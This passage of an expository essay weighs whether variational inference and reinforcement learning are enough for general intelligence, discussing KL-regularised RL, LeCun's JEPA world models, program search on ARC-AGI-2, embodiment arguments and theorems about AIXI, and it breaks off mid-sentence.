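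Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. $L$ also measures compression, because a coding scheme based on the model can store the text in almost exactly $L$ bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

The usual argument for expecting prediction to produce understanding is based on compression. Suppose a text contains "347 × 29 = 10063". A model that guesses the five digits of the answer at random needs 16.6 bits to encode them, while one that can multiply needs almost none. A model that has memorised this product also needs almost none. But decompressing the text also requires the model, and a table of every product would take far more space than a method for multiplying. With enough varied text, storing the rule takes less space than storing the cases.

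Pretraining is not variational inference in the usual sense, though one can call it a special case of minimising free energy. Variational inference is named for its use of an approximate belief $q$ about hidden causes. A standard language model has no hidden causes to sum over, so it computes the probability of a text exactly, one token at a time, and needs no $q$.

### What reward does to a pretrained model

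The variational connection returns when developers add reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start with what happens if a language model maximises reward alone. The best policy is then to write the highest-scoring text every time, which destroys the variety and often the fluency of the original model. The usual remedy is KL-regularised RL, which maximises

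$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the pretrained model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same conditioning on success as in control as inference, with the pretrained model as the prior.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution gives $r(x) = \beta\ln\pi^*(x) - \beta\ln\pi_0(x) + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

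$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*].$$

The first term is constant, so maximising $J$ means bringing $\pi$ as close as possible to $\pi^*$, which is variational inference. This method avoids the gambler's mistake if the model writes the whole text itself, since no outside luck is involved. For an agent that deals with customers or websites, the responses from the world again have to be held fixed.

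Suppose a pretrained model answers a question correctly with probability 0.01, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Each correct answer's weight is multiplied by $e^{1/0.2} \approx 148$. The correct answers then have a total weight of 1.48 against 0.99 for the wrong ones, so the new probability of being correct is 0.60. If the original probability is one in a million, the same calculation gives only about 0.00015.

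| Original probability of a correct answer | Strong penalty, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | Weak penalty, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.993 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.60 | almost 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000027 | 0.00015 | 0.998 |

The penalty keeps the second model from learning the right answer. With $\beta = 0.2$, answering correctly every time would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of $0.2 \times \ln(1{,}000{,}000) = 2.76$. When the penalty is strong, the pretrained model therefore determines which questions RL can help with.

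A weak penalty removes that obstacle in theory, as the bottom right cell shows, but the formula gives only the end result of training. Training still has to find a correct answer to reward. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question correctly and tries it 10,000 times, there is a 99% chance that it never succeeds and learns nothing from the reward. The prior matters because the search starts from it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early, so a trained model may stay close to its prior even without a penalty.

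None of this sets a permanent limit. If developers made the trained model the new reference and repeated the process, three rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ would raise a probability of one in a million to 0.77. Practice on easy questions can also improve the answers to hard ones, an effect the formula leaves out because it treats each question separately. Only experiments can therefore settle whether RL creates new abilities or mainly brings out existing ones.

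Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RL is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They point out that RL without the penalty ruins the model, while some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being RL. Their argument is good for writing inoffensive, varied text, which was their main concern, but less convincing for a maths problem with one right answer, where the user wants the model to give that answer every time.

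### Reasoning as a hidden cause

Language models now usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this does give them something like a hidden cause. Many chains could lead to the same answer, and summing over all of them is impossible. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, train on the bound

$$\log P(\text{correct}\,|\,x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log \pi(\text{correct}\,|\,x,z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|x,y)\,\|\,\pi(z|x)\big].$$

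Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the chain of reasoning, and $y$ is a known correct answer. A second model, $q$, is given the answer and proposes reasoning that could lead to it. The main model learns from proposals that are plausible given the question alone and that produce the correct answer.

This addresses the one-in-a-million problem. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model that reasons from the question alone may rarely produce anything useful when the question is too hard. Someone who knows the answer can often work backwards from it. But $q$ may just insert the answer into the reasoning without deriving it, so Zhou and colleagues trained $q$ on chains that the main model had written without seeing the answer, giving more weight to those that worked. The method also needs a known answer, so it is unsuitable for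 problems nobody has solved.

On five sets of maths problems, a small model trained this way averaged 55.7%, compared with 51.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. Without the answer hint, the variational method averaged 48.2%. The 4.3-point gain over fine-tuning is modest, and much of the model's skill came from the stronger models that wrote the reasoning in the dataset. A model of the same size trained with RL scored 41.5%, but it learned from different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

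Zhou and colleagues also show that ordinary RL with a right-or-wrong reward resembles inference, because each update moves the model's reasoning towards the posterior, the distribution of its own chains of reasoning given that they succeeded. The size of the update is proportional to the model's current success rate, so a question it gets right half the time has 50 times the weight of one it gets right 1% of the time. GRPO, a widely used RL method, reduces that ratio to about ten. The variational objective avoids this bias because it maximises the logarithm of the success rate, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%.

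Other researchers replace written reasoning with internal vectors. In *ReGuLaR* (2026), an encoder produces a series of hidden reasoning states and a decoder learns to recover the written steps from them, much as DreamerV3 reconstructs images. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) keeps optimising while the model answers, alternating between writing out a solution and adjusting the vector it was generated from. Each round raises a variational bound. Variational inference can therefore be part of how language models are built, but the standard method works without it.

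### Sutton's objection that imitation has no goal

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, accepts that an agent should learn from prediction as well as reward, but thinks language models predict the wrong thing. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. Patel, a podcaster, suggested that this still gives them a good prior, because they can get some answers right and then improve through experience. Sutton replied that a prior has to be an initial belief about some truth. In RL, he said, the right action is the one that brings reward, but a model that only imitates has no goal, so "there's no right thing to say" and what it learns can't serve as a prior.

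Patel answered that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton disagreed, because predicting a token doesn't influence which token comes next. Patel's better reply was that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so RL can evidently give them the goal of solving a problem. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, which he sees as mostly computation, but said an agent has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

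Korbak and colleagues' formula supports Patel on the narrower point that a pretrained model can serve as a prior without a goal of its own, because the reward supplies one afterwards. The quality of that prior can then be expressed as a number, such as 0.01 or one in a million. Sutton is right that nothing in the model marks one answer as better than another before any reward arrives, but this is an objection to pretraining alone, which few supporters of the combined view would defend.

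His stronger argument is historical. He says researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add learning from experience, but in practice this "has always turned out to be bad", because they get locked into the human approach and more scalable methods overtake them. AlphaZero, for example, surpassed the original AlphaGo without training on human games. Patel thinks most future computation may well go into learning from experience, but he sees no reason why that learning can't start from a language model.

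Patel and Sutton also disagree about how people learn. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton calls imitation a small addition to the trial and error that humans share with squirrels. Even if Sutton is right about most learning, seal hunting counts against starting from nothing, because the hunters' knowledge took many generations to build up.

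Sutton's view is much closer to the Dreamer approach. His ideal agent has a policy, a value function, a way to represent its current situation, and a model of what its actions will lead to. DreamerV3 has all four and learns them from its own experience. The dispute is therefore more about whether an agent should begin by predicting human behaviour or the results of its own actions than about whether prediction and RL belong together.

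The Go example is a less useful guide to that choice than it seems, because a beginner playing against itself wins about half its games and so gets useful rewards from the start, with or without human examples. A program that types random symbols will almost never produce a proof, so it would get almost no reward to learn from. For problems like that, an agent without a human prior would need to start on a long series of easier problems, which a person or some other process would have to supply.

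## The view that further ingredients are needed

Sutton objected that language models predict what people would say rather than what will happen. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, goes further and thinks an agent learning about the physical world should not predict raw observations. Other critics think a learner needs knowledge built in by its designers, or a body it must maintain. Those who think variational inference and RL suffice usually answer that a system can learn the missing ingredient, or that the ingredient is one of the choices these methods already leave to the designer. The strength of that answer depends on whether any result could show it to be wrong.

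### LeCun's case against predicting every detail

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but a self-driving system may need thousands of RL trials to learn that taking a bend too fast leads to a bad outcome. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, attributes the difference to what the teenager already knows about how things move. He argues that people and animals learn this mostly by watching, so an agent should also learn a world model from observation and keep dangerous experiments to a minimum. He expects RL without a world model to need far too many trials, because the reward, a single number per trial, provides so little information.

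LeCun objects to training models to predict video because most of what a video contains isn't worth predicting. Suppose a model needs 10,000 bits to encode each second of a drive, nearly all of them for moving leaves and one for whether the car ahead turns left or right at a fork. Describing the leaves 1% better saves about 100 bits, while predicting the turn perfectly saves one. Training the model to assign high probability to the video therefore puts more weight on the leaves, though a driver needs to know about the turn. A model with unlimited data and capacity would learn both, so the objection is about what suffices in practice.

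In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) compare this with how science works. The gas law predicts pressure from temperature and volume without using the positions of individual molecules. LeCun adds that a language model can give each possible next word a probability, whereas nobody can do this usefully for each possible video frame. Even a 64 × 64 greyscale image with 256 shades has about $10^{9864}$ possible versions. But the number of possibilities can't fully explain the difficulty, because there are also about $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and language models handle these by predicting one token at a time. Some video models similarly predict small patches of an image one at a time. LeCun replies that this works poorly because so much of the detail in the next frame can't be inferred from the earlier ones.

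Dreamer 4 is evidence against the strongest version of this view. It learned to generate Minecraft video well enough for an agent to practise inside it and sometimes find diamonds. But Minecraft's blocky world has much less of the fine, unpredictable detail LeCun has in mind, such as ripples on a real pond.

LeCun's criticism of language models has held up less well. In 2022 he wrote that giving such a model a goal while it runs was "essentially impossible" and that its reasoning was very limited. Triggs (2026), in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, describes current models that reason through complex problems, use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. LeCun now grants that some systems search by generating many answers and selecting the best, but he calls this a very primitive kind of search. His argument about learning from the physical world is better. Dina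 (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he told an audience in Paris in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. This supports training on video, which Dreamer 4 also did, but it doesn't yet give a reason to avoid generating video.

### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns an observation $x$ into an embedding $s_x$, a list of numbers meant to keep what matters. A second encoder does the same for what comes next, $y$. A predictor then estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$, with the help of a variable $z$ that stands for whatever $x$ doesn't settle. The system's energy is the prediction error for the best choice of $z$:

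$$F(x,y) = \min_z D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two embeddings. If $x$ is a clip of a car approaching a fork, $s_x$ might contain its position and speed but not the trees beside the road, and $z$ might be 0 for left and 1 for right. When the car goes left, $z = 0$ gives the lower energy.

An energy is a score for how badly $y$ fits $x$. Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to add up to 1 over all possible futures, so nobody has to compute that enormous sum. But the requirement is useful, because it forces a model to lower the probability of other futures when it raises the probability of one. Without it, lowering the energy of the true future can lower the energy of every other future too.

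This is why a JEPA can collapse. The easiest way to get zero prediction error is to give every image the same embedding. A car turning left, a car turning right and an empty road then all have zero energy, and the model has learned nothing. A second kind of collapse occurs if $z$ can hold as much information as $s_y$, because the predictor can then ignore $s_x$ and copy $s_y$ from $z$. LeCun proposes preventing this second kind by limiting the information in $z$, for example by allowing it only a few possible values or by adding noise to it.

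Preventing the first kind takes more ingenuity. Contrastive methods show the system wrong futures and train it to give them high energy, but LeCun warns that the number of wrong examples needed may grow exponentially with the size of the embedding. He prefers methods that force the embeddings to carry information. One of these, VICReg, adds two penalties. The first penalty applies when any number in the embedding hardly varies from image to image, which rules out a constant embedding. The second applies when two of the numbers rise and fall together. This stops an encoder from filling the whole embedding with copies of a ball's horizontal position, so it has to record something else as well, such as the ball's height. Other researchers freeze an encoder already trained on other images, or use a slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the targets.

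Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, whose team includes LeCun, reduced the training objective to two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

Here $z_{t+1}$ is the embedding of the next image, not the extra variable above, and $\hat z_{t+1}$ is its prediction from the current embedding and action. SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve along each one. It therefore penalises an encoder that gives every image the same embedding. Only the weight $\lambda$ needs tuning, compared with six settings in the closest earlier method. The model has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor.

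Maes and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned any physics. When an object jumped to a random place, the prediction error rose sharply in all three test environments. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. This fits LeCun's expectation that such a model will encode where things are and less about how they look.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves a stronger result for an idealised world. Suppose there are $N$ hidden variables, each following a bell curve, with correlation $\rho$ between successive observations. If the embeddings must follow the same kind of curve, the prediction error can't fall below $2(1-\rho)N$, which is 0.2 per variable when $\rho = 0.9$. It reaches that minimum only when the encoder has recovered the true variables, up to a rotation or reflection. For example, reversing the sign of every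 value further than 1 from zero would preserve the bell curve, but it would raise the error because similar states on either side of the cut-off would get very different embeddings.

The paper also proves that, in the class of worlds it considers, only the bell curve has this property. The state of a door that is either open or shut doesn't follow a bell curve, so the exact guarantee doesn't extend to most real scenes.

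### Planning without rewards

LeWorldModel learns from recordings of observations and actions, with no rewards. To plan, it encodes the current image and an image of the goal, runs random action sequences through the predictor, and keeps those whose final embedding is closest to the goal's. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. After carrying out the first few actions, it plans again from a new image.

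On Push-T, where an agent must push a block into position, this method succeeded 18% more often than the closest earlier method. It also beat DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder, and planned up to 48 times faster. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both earlier methods did better at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple environment may have too little variety to match the bell curve their method imposes. Both earlier methods are also JEPAs, so these comparisons don't test whether generating images would have been worse.

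Several papers from the second half of 2026 identify a deeper problem, which is that avoiding collapse doesn't make the distances meaningful. Suppose that moving a cup 10 centimetres shifts its embedding by 1, while tipping it over shifts the embedding by only 0.1. If the goal is an upright cup on a marked spot, the squared distance to the goal is 0.01 for a tipped cup on the spot and 0.04 for an upright cup 2 centimetres away, so the planner will choose the tipped cup. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) found that three anti-collapse methods, including LeWorldModel's, mixed tipped and upright cups in this way. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) similarly warns that the usual remedies protect overall statistics, but an encoder may still lose information about what causes what.

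Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, improved LeWorldModel's planning by training its distances to match distances between the true states that matter for the task. This requires someone to know which states matter and supply them during training. LeCun foresaw the need in 2022 and suggested training the model to predict additional quantities relevant to a class of tasks. A reward does a similar job in other systems, so a system trained without one loses that guidance.

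Another difficulty is planning far ahead. LeCun's example is a commute, which a person first plans as a trip to the station and a train journey, and only later as steps towards the door. He proposes stacking JEPAs so that higher levels predict further ahead in less detail and set subgoals for the levels below. *H-JEPA* (October 2026) implements this with a separate embedding space at each level and beats single-level planning with a fraction of the computation. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) points out that the lower level often can't reach the subgoals it receives. In its system, the upper level therefore learns to predict where the lower level will end up. The system succeeded on 50.7% of a set of long robot tasks, with about 10,000 practice episodes allowed per set of tasks. It therefore still learns a good deal by trial and error, even though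 it has no reward to maximise.

The approach has also had some success on real robots. Triggs reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, after training on robot video, completed 65% to 80% of laboratory tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. LeCun left Meta to pursue the approach at his own company, AMI Labs, which plans to build world models for robots, factories and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in its first round in March. A month later, Ineffable Intelligence raised slightly more for nearly the opposite approach. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), AMI had no product in early June.

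### Whether JEPA lies outside the two methods

LeCun's full design has a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that measures discomfort, such as a low battery, and a critic that learns to predict future discomfort. The cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and the critic is a value function. Planning with a learned world model is also a familiar kind of RL. If "RL" covers all of this, LeCun's agent uses it, but the claim that RL is needed then excludes hardly any agent that has goals. LeCun uses the term more narrowly, to mean learning from the rewards that follow when an agent tries things. He replies to Silver and colleagues that most of a world model's parameters are trained by predicting observations, so reward plays a relatively minor role, which supporters of prediction plus RL already accept.

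Variational inference shares much of its mathematics with LeCun's energy-based approach. A free energy reduces to the energy $F(x,y)$ when the temperature falls to zero and the belief about $z$ settles on a single value. LeCun also counts variational autoencoders, which train an encoder and a decoder on the ELBO, among the methods that prevent collapse by limiting information.

In variational inference the observations are fixed, so a model can raise their probability only by explaining them better, whereas a JEPA produces its own targets and can make them perfectly predictable by making them all the same. The variational bound does not prevent this collapse once the targets can change. The anti-collapse term is therefore an addition to the variational objective, and someone who calls JEPA just another model class has conceded LeCun's point that the choice of model class matters.

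A better answer is that models trained to generate observations will learn the same knowledge from an attainable amount of data, though this could be false. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same robot video with the same amount of computation and compare how well they plan.

### Building in objects, causes and parts

LeCun wants machines to learn most of their knowledge of the world by observation. In *Building machines that learn and think like people* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman gave more weight to the structure people bring to learning. They emphasised intuitive physics, causality and compositionality (the ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts). On this view, a system without such structure will need far more examples than a person and will fail when familiar things appear in new arrangements.

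Compositionality could greatly reduce the data a learner needs. With 20 objects and 10 relations such as "on" and "behind", there are 3,800 statements of the form "the cup is on the book". A learner that treats each statement as a separate case has 3,800 things to learn, but one that can combine parts has only 30. Causality matters because something that predicts an event may not cause it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one. A model that has learned only which observations go together has no basis for telling predictors from causes.

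Some researchers in active inference agree that structure is essential. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, including Friston, want an agent to work out for itself which variables exist and which affect which, in settings far richer than the three-ball puzzle. They compare candidate networks by free energy, so an extra variable or link has to improve the fit to the data by more than it adds to complexity.

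The search is hard because there are so many candidates. Five variables can form 29,281 networks without loops, and ten can form more than $4 \times 10^{18}$. Da Costa and colleagues therefore narrow the search with core knowledge, basic assumptions that infants seem to share, and with modules meant to suit a wide range of natural environments. They cite AXIOM, a game-playing agent built on the assumption that the world consists of objects, as a sign that this approach works.

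Variational inference can already compare structures, but saying so may explain very little, because somebody must first supply the candidates and a prior over them. A designer could put the answer to every test question into that prior, and the calculation would still be variational inference. If every kind of built-in knowledge counts as a prior, no experiment could show that the method needs built-in knowledge added to it.

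The reply that a system can learn the structure is much more informative, and it has some support. LeWorldModel's training didn't specify that its videos contained blocks, yet a linear formula can estimate a block's position and angle from the embedding, with correlations of 0.986 and 0.902 to the true values. In a discussion with Manyika, LeCun says that infants understand at around ten months that unsupported objects fall, after weeks of throwing toys from their high chairs. An agent that acts can also learn about causes, for example by pushing a barometer's needle and watching the sky. But reading a block's position from an embedding doesn't show that the model has a concept of objects that transfers to new scenes, and infants start with brains that evolution has shaped. Defenders of this reply still have to show that a general network acquires reusable parts from a realistic amount of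 experience, which one environment with one block can't establish.

### Searching for short programs

Programs are an obvious way to represent reusable parts. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) describe AlexNot, a system with no neural network that they built to see how far explicit rules could go. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles. Each puzzle gives two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so it is hard to write the rules down beforehand or to train a network on a few examples of each.

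AlexNot searches for the program that compresses the examples best. Suppose a puzzle has three output grids of 10 × 10 squares in ten colours. Storing them directly takes 997 bits. If programs consist of operations from a list of 50, each operation takes 5.6 bits, so a three-operation program takes 17 bits. If that program gets two squares wrong, recording their positions and correct colours takes another 23 bits, for a total of 40. A six-operation program with no mistakes takes 34 bits, so it is the better explanation.

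There are 125,000 programs with three operations but nearly 16 billion with six. AlexNot therefore uses an evolutionary search and pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, such as counting and movement. The choice of operations matters just as much. If "mirror the grid" isn't on the list and takes 12 simpler operations to express, there are about $2 \times 10^{20}$ programs of that length to search.

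AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of 0.0035 cents. Case and Danger compare this with the top three results on the private set in 2025. The comparison may favor AlexNot, since designers of pattern-matchers can study the public puzzles. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They report that the combination beat either system alone, which suggests that the two solve partly different puzzles. They don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI. All these systems ran within a contest's computing limits, so the results don't show how well the largest neural models can do.

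AlexNot's compression score is close to a free energy. If a belief $q$ puts all its weight on one program, the program's length is the belief's distance from the prior, and the corrections are the belief's misfit to the observations. AlexNot also returns an approximate probability distribution over answers. A defender of variational inference could therefore claim it as a success. But the people who wrote the operations and pattern-matchers did much of the work, and the variational description doesn't account for their contribution.

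The more serious reply is that a language model trained on text and reward could learn to write programs, test them on the examples and build its own library of operations. If it solved new puzzles this way, the general recipe would have produced search, and critics would have to drop the claim that designers must build it in. If it succeeded only after people had supplied AlexNot's library, the critics would be right.

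### A body with something at stake

Another objection is that a system could solve every puzzle and still lack real agency, because nothing matters to it. A bacterium dies if it stops looking for food, but losing a game has no consequences for a chess program. *Beyond the Engine* (Macrine, 2026) distinguishes real agency from "merely producing sophisticated intelligent outputs". On this account, language models have an engine that generates predictions but no driver, which is a source of goals that come from the system's need to keep itself going. The engine and driver would also need an interface of senses and actions to connect them to the world.

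Macrine names three necessary conditions for sophisticated agency. Roughly, the system's standards of good and bad must come from within, the need to stay viable must apply to its parts as well as the whole, and it must be able to reorganise its own structure. Macrine predicts that more processing alone will never produce autonomous, goal-directed behaviour.

The natural reply is that general intelligence, as defined here, is about reaching goals or acquiring skills. Legg and Hutter's formula measures the reward an agent collects, regardless of whether the agent would mind losing it. DreamerV3 pursues diamonds through a long chain of steps, although failure does nothing to its hardware. Active inference, the theory Macrine draws on, doesn't require the agent to include a body either. Da Costa and colleagues note that the agent's boundary in its models is usually around the brain, which makes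 the body part of the outside world.

Macrine could answer that DreamerV3's behaviour isn't autonomous because its goal came from its designers. But people didn't choose to feel hunger, and they aren't less intelligent because evolution gave it to them. If "autonomous" requires goals that arise from self-maintenance, the prediction about scaling becomes true by definition. The behavioural reply can be just as empty if it is used to dismiss the question of agency, which may matter for other reasons, such as whether a system has interests of its own.

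One version of the embodiment argument is harder to dismiss with this reply. An organism that has to keep itself alive always has problems to solve, without anyone having to invent them, and perhaps this constant pressure is what makes an agent general. Researchers could test this by placing two agents in the same rich world, one that must find energy and repair itself and one that never wears out and earns a point for each pebble it collects. Silver and colleagues would expect both to become broadly capable. If only the first did, defenders of sufficiency could say that survival was a better reward, but they would then have to give up the claim that almost any reward will do.

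## What theorems about ideal agents do and do not prove

No experiment can give an agent unlimited data and computation, so the claim that variational inference and RL are sufficient in principle depends on theorems. The best-known theorems are about AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. AIXI combines the goal of RL with exact Bayesian inference, which is equivalent to variational inference with no restrictions on $q$.

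### How AIXI chooses an action

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent starts with every environment $\nu$ that a computer could simulate and gives each a prior weight $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, so simpler environments count for more. Its prediction is the weighted mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

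where $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ answers the actions $a_{1:t}$ with the observations and rewards $e_{1:t}$.

Suppose the agent has two buttons. A 10-bit program always rewards pressing the left button. A 14-bit program rewards the left button for the first three presses and only the right button after that. The shorter program starts with 16 times the weight of the longer one. If the agent presses left three times and is rewarded each time, that ratio stays the same, because both programs predicted the rewards. If a fourth left press brings no reward, Bayes' rule eliminates the shorter program.

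AIXI considers every possible future, assuming it will take the best action at each of its own turns and averaging over the environment's possible responses, weighted by their probability under $\xi$. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, $\arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a)$, where $h$ is the history so far. This calculation accounts for what AIXI will have learned by each later turn, so in the maze with the cue, it would look at the cue first without any separate bonus for information.

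According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), AIXI reduces the conceptual problems of AI to "pure computational questions", but no program can run AIXI exactly. Even if the list of environments is short, there are $10^{20}$ possible futures over ten steps when each step allows ten actions and ten responses.

### What the guarantees cover

In any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its own future reward converges to the true value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, stress that this result covers only the actions the agent takes, so it may never learn whether other actions would have earned more reward.

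*Goedel Machines* notes that AIXI can also come to match an agent that knew the environment from the start if, and only if, a single policy could do so in every environment under consideration. This condition holds, for example, in fully observed environments where the agent can always recover from a mistake, provided it also looks further and further ahead.

But the condition fails for the set of all computable environments. Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to no reward forever. An agent that chooses the left door does perfectly in one such world, but if the doors are swapped, it gets nothing forever. No learning method can avoid this problem, so it isn't specific to AIXI.

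Some other guarantees are weaker than they sound. AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, but that score is expected reward under $\xi$, which AIXI maximises by definition. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, including doing nothing, because for each policy there is a computable environment that rewards following it and punishes any departure.

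### A prior the agent never corrects

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for passive prediction, where switching languages adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the data keep arriving whatever the predictor believes. But an agent chooses much of its own data, so a prior based on a bad choice of language can keep it away from the evidence that would correct it.

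Leike and Hutter show this with a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy $\pi$, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The prior gives this environment a weight of $\frac12$ and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows $\pi$, so no observation changes their relative weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent remains 91% sure that deviating would end all reward. It therefore expects at most 0.09 from deviating, and will follow $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

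If $\pi$ predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, this version of AIXI earns a third of the available reward, while random guessing would earn half. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a bad enough prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on a Legg–Hutter intelligence measure based on another language. With some languages, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a time-limited version of AIXI from acting.

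Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind such a prior are unnatural choices, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. So even with unlimited computation, exact inference and perfect planning, an agent can act foolishly if its starting assumptions are bad. The theorem shows much less about how specific good assumptions have to be, since the dogmatic prior was designed to cause failure.

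Extra exploration can overcome a dogmatic prior, but it is dangerous when mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment. To do this, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best anyone could do from its present position, so an agent stuck in a pit with no exit counts as optimal.

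### Predicting one's own actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids AIXI's exhaustive search. It has one mixture over environments, $\xi$, and another, $\zeta$, over policies it might be following. It estimates the reward from taking each action now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts, and picks the action with the highest estimate, $\arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$. Each choice improves on the predicted behaviour by one step, and the agent then updates its prediction to include the improvement.

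*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan similarly, because they make plans without knowing what strategy they will follow. For example, someone deciding whether to join a gym might estimate how often they would actually go instead of scheduling every visit.

Under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the agent's own policy has to be among the policies it considers. This requirement is circular because the policy depends on the agent's predictions about itself. Theorists deal with the circularity by assuming a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that use it.

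In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the original convergence proof made unjustified assumptions, and they repair it by adding a little random exploration. They also introduce AIQI, which predicts its future reward directly from its history and each available action, much as Q-learning does, without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. They prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of optimal, provided its set of possible predictors includes the correct one for its own behaviour. AIQI is the first agent without an environment model to have such a guarantee.

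The guarantee sets no limit on how long the agent takes to become near-optimal, and it treats traps the same way BayesExp's guarantee does. For an agent to come within 0.1 of optimal with $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem allows random exploration on at most one step in 10,000. At that rate, an agent with ten actions, one of them always fatal, would take the fatal one by chance after about 100,000 steps on average.

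### Whether universal AI maximises empowerment

AIXI belongs to the RL tradition, but Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that its way of choosing actions is equivalent to minimising expected free energy, and that it also maximises variational empowerment. If they are right, RL and active inference would have the same ideal agent. The paper has no experiments, so these claims depend entirely on the derivation.

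Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. Let $z$ be a sequence of actions and $s'$ the state that results. Then

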